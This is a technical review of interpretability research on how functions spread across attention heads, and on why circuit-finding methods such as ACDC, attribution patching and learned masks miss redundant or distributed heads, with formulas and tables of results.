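Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a 67-million-parameter model with four layers and six attention heads per layer. They let VPD split the model's 24 matrices into up to 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were still in use after training. On average, 205 of these are needed at each token position.

Most query and key pieces in the second layer (layer 1, counting from zero) have some weight in every head. This is only weak evidence of a shared function, because a piece can have weight in a head without doing anything useful there. To see what the pieces do, Bushnaq and colleagues split up the attention scores, the numbers that the softmax turns into attention weights. With $x_i$ and $x_j$ for the residual stream at the two positions, the score in head $h$ is a sum over pairs of a query piece $q$ and a key piece $k$:

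$$\sum_{q,k} (V_q \cdot x_i)\,(U_q^h \cdot U_k^h)\,(V_k \cdot x_j)$$

The outer factors are the same for every head in the layer. Only the middle factor differs between heads, and in this model it also depends on the distance between the tokens. So one pair of pieces can direct attention in all six heads at once, more strongly in some than in others.

Head 1 of this layer places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so a researcher working with whole heads would label it the previous-token head. Several other heads in the layer do the same thing less strongly. In the decomposition, this behavior comes from one query piece, number 316, and one key piece, number 329, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. The two pieces interact most strongly at short distances, both in head 1 and in other heads.

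Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the layer's query pieces one at a time, and only removing piece 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing this one pair's contribution from the scores eliminated that attention in every head that had a strong or moderate amount of it. Ablating only head 1 would have left that attention in the other heads.

The weaker heads seem to use the same rule as head 1 for where to attend but copy different information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions in the residual stream that each head reads from and writes to. The overlap was mostly close to what random matrices would give, and some heads read from directions even less similar to head 1's. If the heads do copy different information, keeping only the strongest previous-token head would lose what the others carry. Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects very weak, and they didn't trace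 what later layers do with each head's output.

Query piece 316 also pairs with key piece 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they make heads attend to the last boundary in the text. Heads 0 and 5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, while head 4 attends much further back.

Other functions involve fewer heads. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and combines with a key piece for "it" to detect phrases like "it is". This interaction is strong in head 3, slight in head 5 and nearly absent in the other heads. A single head can therefore be a reasonable unit of analysis for one function but a poor one for another in the same layer.

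### Six pieces or 150?

The method can also find the pieces behind one prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of pieces that preserves this prediction, with and without the adversarial search.

| Search | Pieces found | Probability of "her", other pieces removed | Probability of "her", worst combination found |
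|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial ablations | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With adversarial ablations | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Some of the six pieces carry the femaleness of "princess" forward to "lost", and others respond to "lost" by promoting pronouns. Running only these six predicts "her" more confidently than running the full model. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress other routes through the model that would predict something else. Keeping only the pieces that help most therefore gives a good score but a misleading account of how the model makes its prediction.

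The conclusion that six pieces are too few is more secure than the figure of 150. An optimiser can leave pieces partly active in combinations that no text would produce, and some of the 150 may be needed only to withstand those combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete resistance to such attacks desirable.

The decomposition isn't close to that anyway. The KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's is 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25.3 after 160. Even without an adversary, a model run on only the pieces with nonzero importance predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The results also come from one very small model, and the detailed study of attention mostly covers one layer. They are good evidence that a function can extend over several heads, but not of how common this is in large models.

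### Other ways to divide up attention

Another approach is to replace each attention layer with one that has many more, simpler heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. The new layer is trained to match the original layer's output. Each new head writes along a single direction in the residual stream, and only the most active heads are used at each token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 new heads replace a layer's original 12, with 64 active at a time. Anthropic's researchers had tried something similar and got messy results, which they blamed on training difficulties.

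He and colleagues found that about 25% of the new heads correspond to functions spread across several original heads. One of these new heads performs induction only for the word "you", and heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M split that function almost equally. Both are induction heads, so this may be two similar heads sharing a function. For the remaining 75% or so, the original head may be an adequate unit of analysis. The 25% figure probably depends on the method, because each new head can write only one direction, so an original head that copies many kinds of information has to become many new ones.

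Even smaller units may each hold only part of an answer. For the prompt "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three of the new heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Removing any one of these heads leaves the number ambiguous, even though the other two still work. Without the third head, for example, the number could also be 34 or 35.

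Both VPD and the replacement layers introduce new components. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original heads but does not treat each as a separate step. It writes the residual stream as a sum of features, so an attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to, plus terms for the part of the residual stream that the features don't capture.

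They also calculate how much each head contributes to the connection between two features. For a source feature with direction $v_s$ and activation $a_s$ at position $j$, and a target feature with $v_t$ and $a_t$ at position $i$, the part of the connection that runs through attention is

$$a_s a_t \sum_h A^h_{ij}\; v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s$$

with one term for each head in the layer. The sum includes weak heads automatically, so nobody has to choose a cut-off before measuring the connection.

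Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model than the others in this section. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Heads with large contributions attend to "Sally" partly because of a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed this feature from the attention calculation in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

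Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to disable so many heads because of self-repair, not because the function is widely distributed. When they held the attention patterns of the other heads fixed, they needed to disable fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. The number of heads one has to disable is therefore a poor measure of how many normally take part in the computation.

In another case, they asked the model whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads responds when a stated property fits its object, and another responds when it doesn't. Scaling the output of just one of these heads could flip the answer, and scaling several together had a stronger effect. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Several heads therefore share one function, and each has more than one use.

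The method explains attention scores better than the final attention weights. Positions compete in the softmax, so a head may attend to one token because its scores for other tokens are low. Researchers still have to look for these cases by hand.

### Training models to use fewer connections

Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by training a model with so few nonzero weights that its computations can't spread very widely. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

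The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that performed each one well. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. An early MLP produces one signal that marks a token as a quotation mark and another that indicates whether it is single or double. A single head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

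Gao and colleagues found that the circuits still perform the tasks when everything else in the model is fixed at its average value, and that the full model does badly when only the circuit is removed. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predict text equally well. This suggests that ordinary models use more connections for the same tasks, but the comparison doesn't measure how many heads those connections involve.

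One finding from sparse models applies more directly to ordinary, dense models. A sparse model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text to tell whether it is inside a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This suggests that dense models compute something similar, but they could do so with one head or with several.

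*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in sparse models and in dense ones, including Pythia-70M. A large fraction of the weights can be explained individually in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones. A clean single-head circuit in a sparse model may therefore be a product of the model's training.

Gao and colleagues are trying to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. "Bridges" before every attention layer and MLP translate each model's activations into the other's. They also run computations that begin in one model and continue in the other, and train the sparse model so that the result matches the dense model's output. The results are preliminary. Even a close match would constrain only each layer's inputs and outputs, so one head in the sparse model could still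 correspond to several in the dense one.

Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, so researchers studying the most capable models will still have to work with heads that may share functions.

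## Why do circuit-finding methods miss these heads?

Most researchers look for a circuit by running an automated search over the model's existing heads and MLPs, without first taking its weights apart. Some searches score each part separately while the rest of the model is working, so a spare head scores close to zero. Others look for the smallest set of parts that reproduces the model's output, and adding a spare head only makes that set larger. Both kinds of search can therefore leave out heads that belong to the mechanism, even when they work as designed.

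### Removing connections one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search researchers had been doing by hand. ACDC treats the model as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to a later component's input. To remove an edge, ACDC gives the later component the earlier one's output from a corrupted prompt, while all other components still receive the normal output.

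ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the model's output, trying every edge that enters each component. Write $G$ for the full model, $H$ for the graph so far and $H'$ for the same graph without the edge under test. ACDC removes the edge permanently if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the graph's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, and $\tau$ is a cutoff that the researcher chooses. A head leaves the circuit when it has lost all its outgoing edges.

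The left-hand side is a conditional effect, measured with ACDC's earlier removals still in place. This makes ACDC better than a single-head score at handling a pair of heads when either one is enough. Removing the first head has no effect, but the second then becomes essential, so ACDC keeps it. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model with such a pair, and ACDC kept one head and dropped the other.

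When two heads are interchangeable, the order in which ACDC tests edges determines which head it keeps. By default, it tries removing edges from later layers first and, within a layer, edges from higher-numbered heads first. If both heads are in the same layer, it therefore keeps the lower-numbered one, although head numbers within a layer have no meaning. On an induction task, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they reversed the order within each layer.

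Order can also matter when contributions simply add. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose ten edges contribute equally and removing $n$ of them raises the KL divergence by about $0.01n^2$. Successive removals then raise it by 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and so on. With a cutoff of 0.0575, ACDC would remove the first three edges it tested and keep the other seven.

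When Conmy and colleagues used that cutoff on IOI, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. It missed the two negative name movers, which appeared only when the researchers lowered the cutoff to about 0.004 and the circuit grew to 443 of the model's 32,923 edges. The larger circuit also contained many heads outside the published one, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues call these heads extraneous, but they may not be, since some heads outside the published circuit have moderate effects when ablated.

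When the researchers used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, ACDC didn't find the negative heads at any cutoff. Removing a head that opposes the right answer improves the logit difference, so the removal always passes the test. They also considered having ACDC match the full model's logit difference. Whether ACDC keeps a helpful head then depends on when it tests that head. If the graph has a larger logit difference than the full model at that point, removing the head brings the two closer, and ACDC discards it.

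A suitable cutoff can still catch minor heads. On the docstring task, ACDC found head 1.0, which the original researchers had added to their circuit only later, to improve its score. At the same cutoff, ACDC missed head 1.2, which slightly reduces attention to names in the docstring. Head 1.2 did appear in larger circuits.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge. That is slow for large models, and the number of parts to test can be enormous. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, for example, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by estimating all the effects at once from a gradient. If a head outputs $h$ on the clean prompt and $h'$ on the corrupted one, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the measure of behaviour, the estimated effect of swapping $h$ for $h'$ is

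$$\hat{I} = (h' - h)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component.

The formula approximates the effect of ablating one head in the intact model, so even a perfect estimate would be near zero for each of two redundant heads. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for further errors caused by the approximation itself. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, they found two common ways the formula misses parts with large effects.

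One reason is saturated attention. When a head already places almost all its attention on one token, the softmax is nearly flat, so the gradient is tiny even if a large change in the query or key would move the attention elsewhere. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 6 higher than the second's. The first token then receives 99.75% of the attention. If the corrupted prompt lowers its score by 8, its share falls to 12%, a drop of 88 percentage points. The estimate from the gradient at the starting point is a drop of only 2 points.

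Kramár and colleagues correct this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what happens afterwards. With $A$ for the clean weights and $A'$ for the weights after swapping in the corrupted query or key, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{I} = (A' - A)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}$$

Correcting all queries and keys this way takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In tests on Pythia-12B, it recovered most of the missed effects among attention components. However, it corrects only the scores of the queries and keys. If an earlier head works by changing where another head attends, as the S-inhibition heads do, its effect is still estimated from a gradient that passes through the flat softmax.

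The other error arises when a component's direct effect nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true total.

To avoid this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values:

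$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_\ell\big|$$

This method is called GradDrop. In the example, suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The average is 0.10, ten times the original estimate.

GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of three important neurons in Pythia-12B. For two of them, the direct effects were 5 and 12 times the total effects, as expected when direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Cancellation errors tend to depend on the prompt, and they shrink when averaged over many prompts. For analyzing attention components over a set of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend the softmax correction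 without GradDrop.

Kramár and colleagues also provide a check for effects still missed. After setting aside the highest-scoring components, a researcher ablates random subsets of the rest and compares the average damage with and without each component. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect that the gradient could have missed. The limit applies to each component's individual effect, and they acknowledge that this measure gives less weight to components whose loss later ones compensate for. GradDrop may partly help, because blocking a layer also blocks its compensation, but it was not designed to find backups.

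### Two tokens with the same information

Attention can also hide an effect without any error in the gradient. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe a head that divides its attention equally between two tokens carrying the same information, in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. If one token's attention score falls, the softmax moves the lost weight to the other and the head's output stays the same, which they call attention self-repair. The output changes only when both scores fall.

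The softmax correction by Kramár and colleagues doesn't help here, because the true effect of changing one score really is close to zero. The gradient agrees. Let $a_j$ be the score of token $j$, $s_j$ its attention weight, and $g_j$ the change in the output per unit of weight on that token. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $z$ is the output logit. If all the tokens with substantial weight carry the same information, their $g$ values are equal and every large term in the sum vanishes. The heads that suffer are earlier ones that help set the attention scores, because their gradient has to pass through this step.

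GIM, a method from Edin and colleagues, recalculates the softmax with flatter attention weights in the backward pass. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the first two carry the same information, and the third carries none. The gradient for the first token depends on the product $0.495 \times 0.01$, or about 0.005. GIM's flatter weights raise this product to about 0.03, which moves the estimate towards the effect of lowering several attention scores together.

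GIM also holds the normalisation scale fixed, which removes the rescaling that makes an ablated head look less important. It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the ordinary gradient gives 360 because it counts the change once through the query and once through the key.

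Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. They counted only cases among the most influential 1% of attention weights and chose their thresholds to produce examples for plotting, so these figures don't measure how common self-repair is overall.

The softmax change also seems to matter less than the other two. In one test, Edin and colleagues used GIM to rank the words in a prompt by importance, then measured how much the prediction worsened when they removed the top-ranked words. On a question-answering dataset, Llama-3.2 1B scored 0.69 with all three corrections, 0.68 without the flatter softmax, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.36 without the fixed normalisation scale. On some other models, leaving out the softmax change improved the score. The test ranked words rather than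 heads, but it suggests that uncovering redundant attention contributes little to GIM's success. None of the three corrections reveals two separate heads that supply the same answer.

### Learning which parts to keep

A third family of methods chooses the circuit by training. The researcher gives each head or edge a number between 0 and 1, called a mask. At 1 the part keeps its clean output, at 0 it gets its corrupted output, and values in between mix the two. Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the circuit's predictions close to the full model's, with a penalty for each part kept. The researcher then rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

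Because this method adjusts the masks together, it can detect that removing both of two heads would hurt prediction. But the penalty on retained parts discourages keeping both. Suppose removing two interchangeable heads raises prediction error by 1 and each retained part adds a penalty of 0.1. The total is then 0.2 with both heads, 0.1 with one and 1 with neither, so the best solution keeps exactly one. The masks' starting values determine which one survives, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*.

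The penalty can also remove an entire distributed mechanism. If ten heads each reduce the error by 0.08 and keeping each one adds a penalty of 0.1, the best solution drops all ten, even though this raises the error by 0.8. A penalty below 0.08 would keep them, along with any other parts that reduce the error by slightly more than the penalty.

### Noising, denoising and logic gates

These searches all normally use noising, which puts corrupted activations into a clean run. Chen and colleagues explain what noising misses by treating the connections into a component as logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. They built each gate in a one-layer toy model with two heads. The heads contribute 1 each in the AND and OR gates, and 1 and 1.5 in the ADDER gate.

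| Gate | Both heads clean | One head clean | Neither head clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Noising corrupts one input of a clean run, so it compares the first two columns of outputs. This changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates but not the OR gate. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores one clean input, so it compares the last two columns. This changes the output of the OR and ADDER gates but not the AND gate, which needs both inputs.

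A search that keeps earlier removals in place as it tests the next one can recover part of the missing gate. In the toy model under noising, ACDC and learned masks kept one input to the OR gate, while the gradient method found neither input. Under denoising, the methods gave the same results for the AND gate.

Chen and colleagues also work out that the smallest circuit matching the full model's output needs every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. A search for the smallest faithful circuit should therefore discard duplicates, and keeping them requires changing the goal of the search rather than improving the search.

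They define completeness by removing the circuit from the full model and measuring how much the model's predictions change. This is simpler than removing the same parts from both the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. Under this definition, the smallest complete circuit needs every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate, because removing one input is enough to disable an AND gate.

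Chen and colleagues address this by using noising and denoising together. In ACDC, they remove an edge only if the sum of its effects under noising and denoising is below the cutoff. In attribution patching, they add the estimates from the clean and corrupted runs. With learned masks, they train one mask for each kind of intervention and average the two, because training a single mask for both can make the two goals interfere with each other.

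Researchers can also compare the circuits found by noising and denoising to label the edges. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. In GPT-2 small on IOI, the OR gates mostly joined heads from the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while the AND gates mostly joined heads from different classes. This fits the idea that OR gates connect interchangeable heads.

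Chen and colleagues tested the combined search on three tasks with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model noticeably more than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for attribution patching, which finds no OR edges under noising. The combined circuits also varied less across random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the average number of edges that differed between two runs fell by 89.6 with learned masks, 21.8 with ACDC and 4.7 with attribution patching.

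Attribution patching had little to gain because it tends to drop both copies in every run, whereas the other methods keep a different one each time. Some of the improvement for learned masks may come from averaging two masks, which would reduce random variation even if the model had no OR gates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits don't reproduce the full model's output significantly better. Their analysis predicts this, because a second input to an OR gate adds nothing while the first is working.

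### What three gates leave out

Real heads don't fit the three gates neatly. An input to an OR gate would have no noising effect, and an input to an ADDER gate would have equal noising and denoising effects. On IOI with unrelated names, name mover 9.9 falls between the two, with a denoising effect almost nine times its noising effect. Chen and colleagues' search treats the name movers as inputs to an ADDER gate at the model's output, but a different cutoff on the same scores could put 9.9 in an OR gate.

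They try to control this problem by giving the noising and denoising circuits the same number of edges. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes weak ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and the comparison labels them as AND edges. The proportions of the three gates also depend on the search method. ACDC finds nearly equal numbers of each, while attribution patching and learned masks find far fewer OR edges. We therefore can't use these counts to measure how much redundancy the model contains.

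In the toy OR gate, both heads write their signal in the clean run. If a backup head instead writes nothing while the name movers are working, denoising will miss it too, because its clean output contains nothing to restore. Head 10.2 may be partly like this, since its noising and denoising scores are similar but it matters much more once the name movers are removed.

Some mechanisms fall between AND and OR. Suppose a component responds when at least two of three heads are active. It still responds if one head is corrupted, and restoring one head in a corrupted run isn't enough to make it respond. All three heads therefore score zero under both interventions. Chen and colleagues state that any circuit is a combination of their gates. This rule is equivalent to an OR of three ANDs, but the ANDs would need intermediate components, and here the three heads feed directly into one component.

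The gates also don't distinguish heads that support a prediction from heads that oppose it. The combined search measures how far the predictions move, in either direction, so it can label both ordinary and negative name movers as ADDER inputs.

### How the choice of ablation changes the circuit

The same search method gives different results depending on what replaces the removed activations. Conmy and colleagues compared automatically found circuits with published ones, using a score where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is random guessing. They tested ACDC, a learned mask and a gradient ranking, replacing activations either with those from corrupted prompts or with zeros.

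| Method | IOI, corrupted | IOI, zeros | Greater-than, corrupted | Greater-than, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Learned mask | 0.823 | 0.486 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Gradient ranking | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

When ablated activations are replaced with zeros, ACDC does little better than chance on IOI, and the learned mask does far worse than chance on greater-than, the task about the end year of a war.

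Replacing activations with zeros sometimes works better than using corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues also tested small transformers built to run a specific program, so the correct circuit is known. On one that reverses a list, ACDC scored 0.200 with corrupted prompts and 1.000 with zeros. Some parts of these models depend only on a token's position, so changing the words doesn't affect them. The researchers had already randomised the position signals in the corrupted prompts, because ACDC would otherwise have missed these parts completely. Docstring heads 0.2 and 0.4 are hard to find for a similar reason.

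Agreement with a published circuit is also an imperfect standard, because researchers can overlook heads, and a method that finds one they missed will score lower for it. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what their comparison can establish.

Researchers' judgment of a circuit also depends on whether they remove heads or edges. Conmy and colleagues tested several versions of the docstring circuit by replacing the activations outside each version with those from prompts that used random argument names.

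| Version | Edges kept | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 |
| The eight published heads, with all their connections | 464 | −0.62 |
| Only the connections that the researchers proposed | 37 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, searching by logit difference | 98 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, searching by KL divergence with a low cutoff | 258 | 0.58 |

Cutting the circuit from 464 edges to 37 lowers the logit difference by about 1, or roughly 0.002 per removed edge. A researcher who tested those edges one at a time would probably have ignored most of them. The 98-edge circuit does much better than the 464-edge one, so the number of edges matters less than which ones the circuit keeps.

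Conmy and colleagues converted the published IOI circuit into 1,041 edges and tested it on one sentence template with activations from the unrelated-names prompts. The circuit reached a logit difference of 3.24, which is 79% of the full model's 4.11. Wang and colleagues had obtained 87% by mean-ablating heads at particular positions. The prompts also differ, so the method may not explain the whole gap, but a circuit's percentage means little without a description of the ablation.

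### Does the benchmark reward finding redundant heads?

Researchers now compare circuit-finding methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* (2025) introduced. Each method ranks the model's edges, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges, with 1 for a circuit that matches the full model, the two scores are

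$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR means the circuits perform the task well, and a low CMD means their performance is close to the full model's. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD for explaining everything the model does, including undesirable behaviour.

An entry to that competition, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), combined a learned mask with several gradient methods and reported the best results on the leaderboard for both scores. In a later revision of their paper, Edin and colleagues report higher CPR for GIM. These are their figures for IOI:

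| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge separately | 2.30 | 1.21 | – | – |
| Learned mask | 0.97 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Combined mask and gradients | 2.23 | 1.88 | – | – |
| Plain attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 3.54 | 2.54 |

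Across all tasks and models, GIM averages 2.13, compared with 1.56 for attribution patching with averaged gradients, the next best method that runs on every model. On CMD, the two are about equal. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is mainly better at distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones, which matters for CPR because its ranking accounts for sign.

Many of these scores are well above 1, so the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. A method can achieve this by leaving out heads that oppose the answer, so CPR rewards omitting the negative name movers. CMD counts scoring too high as an error, so it better shows whether a circuit includes them.

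Neither score improves when a method finds both members of a redundant pair instead of just one. Suppose only three of a model's ten edges matter. Edges A and A′ are interchangeable and supply half the performance, and edge B supplies the other half. The table gives the average CMD over circuits of one to ten edges.

| Ranking | CMD |
|---|---|
| A, then B, with A′ anywhere later | 0.05 |
| A, then A′, then B | 0.10 |
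| B first, with A and A′ at random places among the rest | about 0.17 |

The best ranking under the benchmark puts one copy near the top, and the position of the other doesn't matter. A method that recognises that both copies matter and ranks them together has twice the error. The benchmark penalises missing both copies, so it rewards gradient methods for finding one. To reward finding the second, it would have to remove the circuit from the model, or remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compare the two.

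The benchmark also can't measure whether a method finds a function that occupies part of several heads. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that the benchmark's circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs.

Patching each edge separately measures its effect with all the other edges intact, so two fully redundant edges each score zero. *MIB* still reports a nearly perfect CMD of 0.01 for this method in GPT-2 small on IOI, the task whose backup heads researchers have studied most. A perfect CMD is 0, and a random ranking scores 0.75.

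## How can negligible heads be told from distributed or redundant ones?

When ablating a head barely changes the score, further ablations can narrow down the reason. The tests in use differ mainly in which other heads are ablated during the measurement. Testing more combinations gives more information but takes more compute.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed two tests to go with faithfulness. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit and $F$ the average logit difference. For a set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score is

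$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

A circuit $C$ is complete if this score is small for every $K \subseteq C$. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either one is enough to perform the task. $C_1$ alone is faithful. But removing $K = C_1$ from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, while the model still works through $C_2$, so $C_1$ is incomplete.

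A circuit is minimal if, for every head $v$ in it, there is some set $K$ of other circuit heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The combined circuit $C_1 \cup C_2$ is minimal, because removing $C_2$ makes every head in $C_1$ necessary.

The incompleteness and minimality scores both measure the effect of ablating heads when others are already ablated. Running $C \setminus K$ means ablating both $K$ and $O$, the set of all omitted heads. The incompleteness score is therefore the size of the effect of ablating all of $O$ when $K$ is already ablated. The minimality score is $|d(v \mid O \cup K)|$, the size of the effect of ablating $v$ when $O$ and $K$ are already ablated. A complete circuit can still omit heads that matter individually, because omitted contributions that cancel each other add nothing to any incompleteness score.

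A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled $K$ in three ways: ten random subsets, each class of heads, and ten sets built one head at a time to make the score large. The random subsets and the classes gave small scores, but the third method gave scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference.

The baseline circuit without backups did badly even on the first two kinds of set. On the sets built one head at a time, the two circuits had similarly large scores, so adding the backups fixed the gap found in the easier tests but not the worst one.

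The worst sets mix several classes of heads, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. One contains heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2. All four sets they list include at least one previous-token head and one induction head, so the heads omitted from the circuit may include substitutes for that early part of it.

The two effects Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured for the 118 omitted heads, 1.44 with $K$ empty and 1.08 with $K = C$, are also incompleteness scores. Under this kind of ablation, the circuit is incomplete at both extremes of $K$.

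In the minimality test, the heads that had to be removed first to expose a head's effect were usually the rest of its own class. After duplicate-token heads 0.10 and 3.0 are removed, also removing 0.1 lowers the circuit's score from 1.90 to 0.60. But removing 9.6 after name movers 9.9 and 10.0 raises the score from 1.91 to 2.11. Head 9.6 still passes because the formula takes the absolute value of the change, so passing shows that a head makes a difference but not that it helps.

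Wang and colleagues ran this test only on heads inside the circuit, but it would be just as useful on an omitted head. A single set $K$ with a large effect proves that the head is not negligible, though failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the head can be ignored.

### Ablating heads as a group

A test that needs less compute is to ablate several low-scoring heads at once and compare the joint loss with the sum of their separate losses. As with pairs, a joint loss larger than the sum suggests that the heads compensate for one another, and a smaller one suggests that some heads provide input to others.

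The result depends on whether the group includes the heads that its members cover for. Gong and colleagues measured this on IOI.

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all the backup heads together doesn't reveal their redundancy, because the name movers are still working. Ablating every omitted head with the circuit intact likewise misses heads that would compensate for damage to the circuit, though it can reveal omitted heads that compensate for one another.

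If a group does have a large effect, a researcher can look for the cause by growing or splitting the group. Repeatedly halving a group of 118 heads finds a single responsible head in about seven rounds. This fails for a redundant pair if the two heads end up in different halves, since neither half then has an effect. Testing several random halves of the group is safer, because each has about a one in four chance of containing both heads. The chance that none of ten random halves contains all the redundant heads is about 6% for a pair and 26% for three interchangeable heads. The pair's effect also has to stand out from the effects of the other 57 or so heads in the half.

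### Comparing a group with matched random sets

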